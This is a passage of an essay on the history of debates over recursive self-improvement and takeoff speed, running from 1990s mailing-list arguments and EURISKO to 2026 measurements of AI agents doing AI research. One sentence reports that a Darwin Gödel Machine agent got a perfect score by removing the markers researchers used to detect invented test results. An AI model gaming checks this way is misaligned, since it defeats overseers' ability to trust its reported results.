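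The post also considered simulation. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms well enough in principle, but simulating a large system directly from them takes far too much computing. Even for ordinary materials, engineers rely on measurement. One commenter quoted Drexler's own book *Radical Abundance*, where he writes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel, and that engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks.

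Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to call protein folding unsolvable even for a superintelligence, and that people had told him so. He added that a designer has an easier task than a biologist, because the designer can choose unusually predictable proteins. Others pointed to approximate methods that predict how molecules behave with a small fraction of the computation a full calculation needs. An AI might run detailed simulations of only a few basic parts, then combine those parts using simpler rules, as chip designers do with transistors.

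Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what an AI could never calculate, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could do without trials, because AlphaFold was trained on a huge collection of laboratory results and nanomachine designers have no comparable data. Another commenter noted that even AlphaFold's predictions contain regions of low confidence, and that errors would build up in a complicated design. If a machine has 100 new parts and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that they all work is 0.6%. At 99.9% for each part, it is 90%. Spare parts and generous safety margins would improve the odds, but the AI would still need a way to find out how reliable its parts were.

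Starting from biology would avoid part of the problem. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in every cell, already build things such as bone, which is only partly protein. Ribosomes prove that such machinery is possible and provide working parts. The LessWrong post replied that an AI would still have to make cells communicate and run complex software, which would also take a lot of research.

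### How soon the world would change

A first working nanomachine would not transform the world by itself. *The first nanofactories*, from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, compares having one to having ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946. Very few people could get anything useful out of it, and decades of development would follow. The comparison assumes that people do the development. An AI could probably shorten those decades a great deal, but how much again depends on how many of the steps are physical tests.

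Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. Researchers have put much more work into the speed of that improvement than into how long those AIs would then need to develop a particular technology, which the paper says hardly anyone has worked out. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and estimating the development time from those assumptions.

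The engineering half of such an estimate has precedents. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, but it took another 41 years for a rocket to reach space. The only public study Epoch AI could name that adds explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's work on energy. Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks, which is fast enough to change the world within a few years. However, the calculation assumes the economy already has the robots.

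## The absence of any working seed AI

The mailing-list arguments about takeoff speed started from a seed AI that nobody had built, much as Binder's calculation starts from an economy that already has robots. The simplest objection was to point this out, and doubters regularly asked for a timetable, a program or a proof.

### Requests for a schedule and for evidence

Late in 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he could build a transhuman intelligence for about what others had estimated a self-replicating machine would cost, which was roughly a billion dollars at the low end. Leitl asked how, and wanted a schedule that accounted for the lesson of *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software projects, that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

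Yudkowsky replied that the people who wanted to build self-replicators had not given a schedule either. He called his cost estimate a "Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers and how much time he thought *Coding a Transhuman AI* would need. If a seed AI proved impossible, he would turn to ever better ways of raising intelligence, from software that pools people's judgements to brain surgery. His answer was candid but gave Leitl nothing to check. Leitl also disliked the words "I could build", because he thought Yudkowsky would end up as an administrator and a team would build the superintelligence. Yudkowsky told him not to be too sure.

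The demand came up again on 18 September 2000, when Leitl (2000) sent the list a long series of questions about Yudkowsky's plans in *Earthweb from transadmin*. He asked how human programmers were supposed to get past the complexity barrier without evolutionary algorithms, and wanted evidence that they could, or at least a theoretical argument. He also wanted proof that a growing AI would stay within its constraints at every step, and that one piece of its code could predict another's behaviour in all circumstances. He said he would regard the proposal as "hot air" until he got convincing answers.

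It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but not to demand proof covering all circumstances, since no engineer could provide that for any complicated program. Leitl couldn't have provided it for the evolved machines he preferred either.

In June 2002 Leitl applied a similar test to Goertzel. Another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, had quoted Goertzel's estimate that a general AI might take a few hundred thousand lines of code and 10 to 20 specialised learning algorithms, making it far smaller than Windows but much harder to debug. In *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, Leitl (2002) didn't find the size absurd, because the human genome is fairly small too. But he said that all the difficulty lay in the algorithms, and that Goertzel had provided no link to the code. He also asked what effect Goertzel's earlier programs had had, and said that people had "seen this so many times before".

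Smigrodzki pointed out a tension between Leitl's view that the projects were too incompetent to get started and his condemnation of them as dangerous. Leitl answered that no current attempt was a threat, but that the ideas might motivate people with a better chance of succeeding.

Ten days later, in the SL4 argument over whether an AI would learn code or language first, Goertzel (2002), in *Seed AI*, told Yudkowsky that his approach was "very unlikely" to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future. Goertzel added that he would be very happy to be proved wrong. He was building an AI himself and expected to succeed, so he can't have been objecting to the whole idea. He also had a rival design to promote, and it did not produce a seed AI either.

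Yudkowsky eventually gave up the work they had been arguing about, and later, on his website, called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes *Singularity Analysis*, *Coding a Transhuman AI* and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, whose theory he no longer thought useful for building an AI from scratch. Leitl and Goertzel were right to doubt that his early designs would work. But he still believed in the intelligence explosion, and had turned to a formal theory of how a mind could precisely modify itself, including the part that makes the modifications.

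### EURISKO

Both sides could point to one real program, EURISKO, which the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics by varying concepts it already knew and keeping the interesting results, with a few hundred heuristics guiding its search. According to Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics another subject for EURISKO to explore.

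This was much harder than Lenat had expected. He explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM's concepts were short pieces of LISP code, and LISP has so much in common with mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful concept. The same kind of change to a useful heuristic almost always made it useless or worse. Lenat therefore designed a language in which each heuristic was a record with dozens of entries, such as when to apply it, what it did and how useful it had been so far. Changing one entry then usually produced a rule that at least made sense.

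EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics as well as on numbers or spaceships. Each record had an entry for its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but the science writer George Johnson wrote that the names of heuristics gradually appeared there instead.

EURISKO's most famous success came in a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. The program then simulated a battle between two fleets, listed the differences between them and proposed several general rules, each of which would have correctly predicted the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles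 between them.

EURISKO's fleet started with about twenty large ships, much like the fleets most human players brought, and ended with 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only five, but the enemy ran out of ships first. The fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

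Lenat put the credit for the win at 60% his and 40% EURISKO's, and thought neither could have won alone. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he removed the rules he thought bad and rewarded the ones he liked. Much of what EURISKO found was loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before.

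EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before first using it. But none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to mathematics, so AM's problem remained. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find.

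Lenat's paper devotes one sentence to the result most relevant to a seed AI. With help, EURISKO could improve its rules of thumb, but it could not improve the control program that used those rules and decided what to work on next. Lenat had written that program in a form EURISKO could edit, but the edits "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on EURISKO's limited knowledge of programming.

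Yudkowsky counted EURISKO among AI's big successes and later wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Given the program's age, a skeptic could reasonably take that as a bad sign. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made superintelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

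### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, according to Hall, many researchers in AI and cognitive science regarded the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". They had decades of disappointing experience behind them. Self-improvement was one of the seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the workshop's organisers, suggested a program called the Advice Taker, which influenced a lot of later work but never learned in the general way he had hoped. Hall thought later systems either learned from experience but only within a field their programmers had marked out, or had a wider range but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

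Hall agreed that the dictum was true of many particular machines and that the evidence so far supported it, but he doubted that it held for every possible machine. He found his argument from the scientific community the most convincing, but he also pointed to human history. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet by his account their technology stayed much the same for a hundred thousand years. Modern humans spread across the planet and kept inventing. Hall concluded that our ancestors had crossed some mental threshold. He thought the case for the fallacy came mostly from brains and programs below the level needed for unlimited improvement.

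### Mahoney's challenge

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to SL4 on 15 June 2008, Mahoney (2008) asked for any working model of recursive self-improvement, however simple. It could be a simulated world whose agents were much less intelligent than people, as long as they made themselves more intelligent by some suitable measure until they reached the limits of the simulation. He excluded genetic algorithms, because they rely on random changes and a test that the agents did not choose. He also excluded agents that received outside information on how to improve. He asked why, if nobody had such a model, anyone should believe that humans were about to start the process in reality.

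Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he estimated that a person learns roughly a hundred times as much information as the brain's genes contain, so people should be able to understand their own design. Against, he argued that an agent able to reliably produce or recognise a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. He also wrote that a program can't output another program with greater algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

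A post by Peter de Blanc, which *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quoted two days later, showed that the claim about complexity was wrong. De Blanc imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in each copy. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many programs are as short as the original's or shorter, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine. They are no more intelligent, because only the model number changes, and it grows by only about 20 binary digits over a million generations. Complexity and intelligence are different things, so a limit on one would imply little about the other.

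Stuart Armstrong, later a researcher on AI risk at Oxford, offered what he admitted was a crude toy model, in which artificially handicapped agents produced offspring without the handicap. He thought he had shown that dumb agents could improve themselves without evolution and that rough measures of superhuman intelligence existed, but he called the connection between the two "the big hole". On 20 June Mahoney rejected the model, arguing that the agents would have to be able to tell for themselves whether the handicap was gone, and that they could rise only to the level of Armstrong's original, unhandicapped agents.

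Mahoney then tried to meet his own challenge. A parent could make a randomly altered copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would die. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, but a child might cheat, and improvement would end once the agents had solved chess. Factoring larger and larger numbers has no such limit. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Mahoney thought solving a problem others had failed at showed only that the solver was slightly more intelligent than they were. He also argued that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. Factoring looks like an exception, since making a new problem takes one multiplication.

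In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero did something close to the chess duel. It began with the rules and random play, trained only against itself, and within hours was stronger than one of the best existing chess programs. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent must already be as intelligent as anything it can produce. It only partly answers Mahoney's challenge, because the rules of chess supplied an outside test and AlphaZero's learning procedure stayed the same as its play improved. In Yudkowsky's terms, that makes the improvement weak.

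By September Mahoney was no longer sure what he was asking for. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he agreed that nobody can cleanly separate a program's code from its data. By his own definitions, a program that rewrote itself was then no different from any program that would do better at its goal if it had more time. He suggested looser examples, including books on how to write books. People have been improving themselves in that sense for centuries, so the looser definition makes his challenge easy to meet. The term was still ambiguous in July 2026, when METR noted that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for strong feedback.

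### Reasoning from failure

The failure to build a seed AI is mainly evidence about how hard it is to build one. Suppose someone in 2000 gave even odds that a small team could do it with the methods of the time, and thought that if so, there was an 80% chance that somebody would succeed by 2010. After ten years without success, that person should lower the probability that it was possible from one in two to one in six. This large drop favours Leitl and Goertzel but, like the complexity brake, has no bearing on how fast a seed AI would improve once it existed.

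The threshold theory predicts that self-improvement will stall in any program below some level of ability, so the stalling of AM and EURISKO is little evidence about a program above that level. This is also a weakness of the theory, since no number of stalled programs could refute it.

But a threshold can give signs before anyone reaches it. If each gain is half the one before, the total comes to twice the first gain, but if each is 99% of the one before, the total is a hundred times the first. The physicists who built the Chicago reactor measured this kind of multiplication as they added layers to the pile, so they knew roughly when it would become critical. AI researchers approaching a threshold should have seen their programs improve themselves further and further before the gains died out.

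They had not seen this by 2007. Hall still thought then that AM and EURISKO had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted, a quarter of a century after EURISKO won its tournaments. On that evidence, nobody was getting nearer to a seed AI by Lenat's route. A single new idea could still have taken a program from far below the threshold to far above it, as Yudkowsky expected, and in that case there would have been no warning.

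### Programs that edit programs

Two systems announced in May 2025 came closer to a seed AI than EURISKO had. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run tests. This agent studies records of tasks it has failed, then proposes and writes a change to its own program. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive of versions that later ones can build on. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

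Much of the gain came from better tools for viewing and editing files, and from letting the agent make several attempts and choose between them. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents did not change. Mahoney would have disqualified the system anyway, because people chose the tests. The system also ran into Finney's problem of measuring improvement. When the researchers tried to stop the agent from inventing test results, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results.

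The other system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, uses the company's Gemini models to suggest changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best. It found a better way of scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. It also sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. Gemini was therefore helping to speed up the training of its successors, but the feedback was weak, since at 1% a round it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

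Both systems breed programs, as Leitl wanted to do in 1998. The main difference is that a language model proposes the mutations, so they break the program much less often than random ones would.

### How much AI research AI does

AI has since taken over a substantial part of the work at the companies that build it, beyond writing most of Anthropic's code. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did so without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

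The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The average also combines very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

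A research project consists of many such tasks, and a 46% success rate on each is still far too low to run a project without people. If the tasks must be done in sequence and each success is independent, the chance of completing five in a row is about 2%.

| Success rate on each task | Five tasks in a row | Ten tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.06% | 0.00004% |
| 46% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
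| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so these chances are probably too low. But the pattern matters to the argument about thresholds. Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% multiplied the chance of finishing five tasks by 32 but still left it tiny. A rise from 80% to 95% would turn an agent that usually needs human help into one that usually doesn't. Steady progress on single tasks could therefore produce a fairly sudden drop in how much human help agents need.

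Researchers at OpenAI thought AI agents lacked judgement more than skill. The Rundown AI reports that those interviewed complained of "AI slop" and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model of 2026. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

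Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, measures something different. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need, so a hundred hours of routine repairs count as much as a hundred hours spent on a decisive idea. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which might inflate the level but is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

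Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers regularly publish this share, along with how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. These figures would give outsiders readings like those the Chicago physicists took from their pile.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving too. It tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Models have also become good at reproducing other people's research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems in 2024 could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in a test called CORE-Bench, and fifteen months later they had largely mastered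 it.

People disagree about how close this loop is to sustaining itself. Naam, who had used complexity theory to argue against a hard takeoff, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. That became harder to maintain in November, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam said he could be wrong and asked for better data.

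### A loop that runs through a company

The loop at OpenAI or Anthropic is very different from a lone program editing its own source code. People choose what to work on, agents write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and staff and other agents check the results. The company then spends months training a new model in its data centres, and the agents start using that model. Claude, for example, helps to make a different model that replaces it, rather than editing itself.

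People are still involved in most stages. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks they worked on for four to eight hours. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks they can't do make up a larger share of the remaining work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists these tasks and computing power as possible constraints on further progress. If Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, or from better ideas.

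This loop would not satisfy Mahoney, because the models constantly get outside information and tests. That makes it a less pure example of self-improvement but more powerful in practice. EURISKO had a few personal computers and one man who weeded out its bad rules each morning, whereas Claude can draw on the judgement of thousands of people, and the company's revenue pays for more computers.

Involving a company also makes the loop slower and easier to notice. Smigrodzki worried in 2002 that a few "geeks with workstations" in an autocratic state could work on AI unobserved, and Leitl replied that such a group would get nowhere. Building a leading model now takes so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide. Training runs would still be necessary even if people no longer did any of the research. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement,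 the available computing power determines the pace.

In 1998, Leitl wrote that a superintelligence would be the product of a "superorganism (team)". His remark describes this arrangement better than Yudkowsky's plan did, although he did not foresee that the team would include many copies of the machine it was trying to improve.
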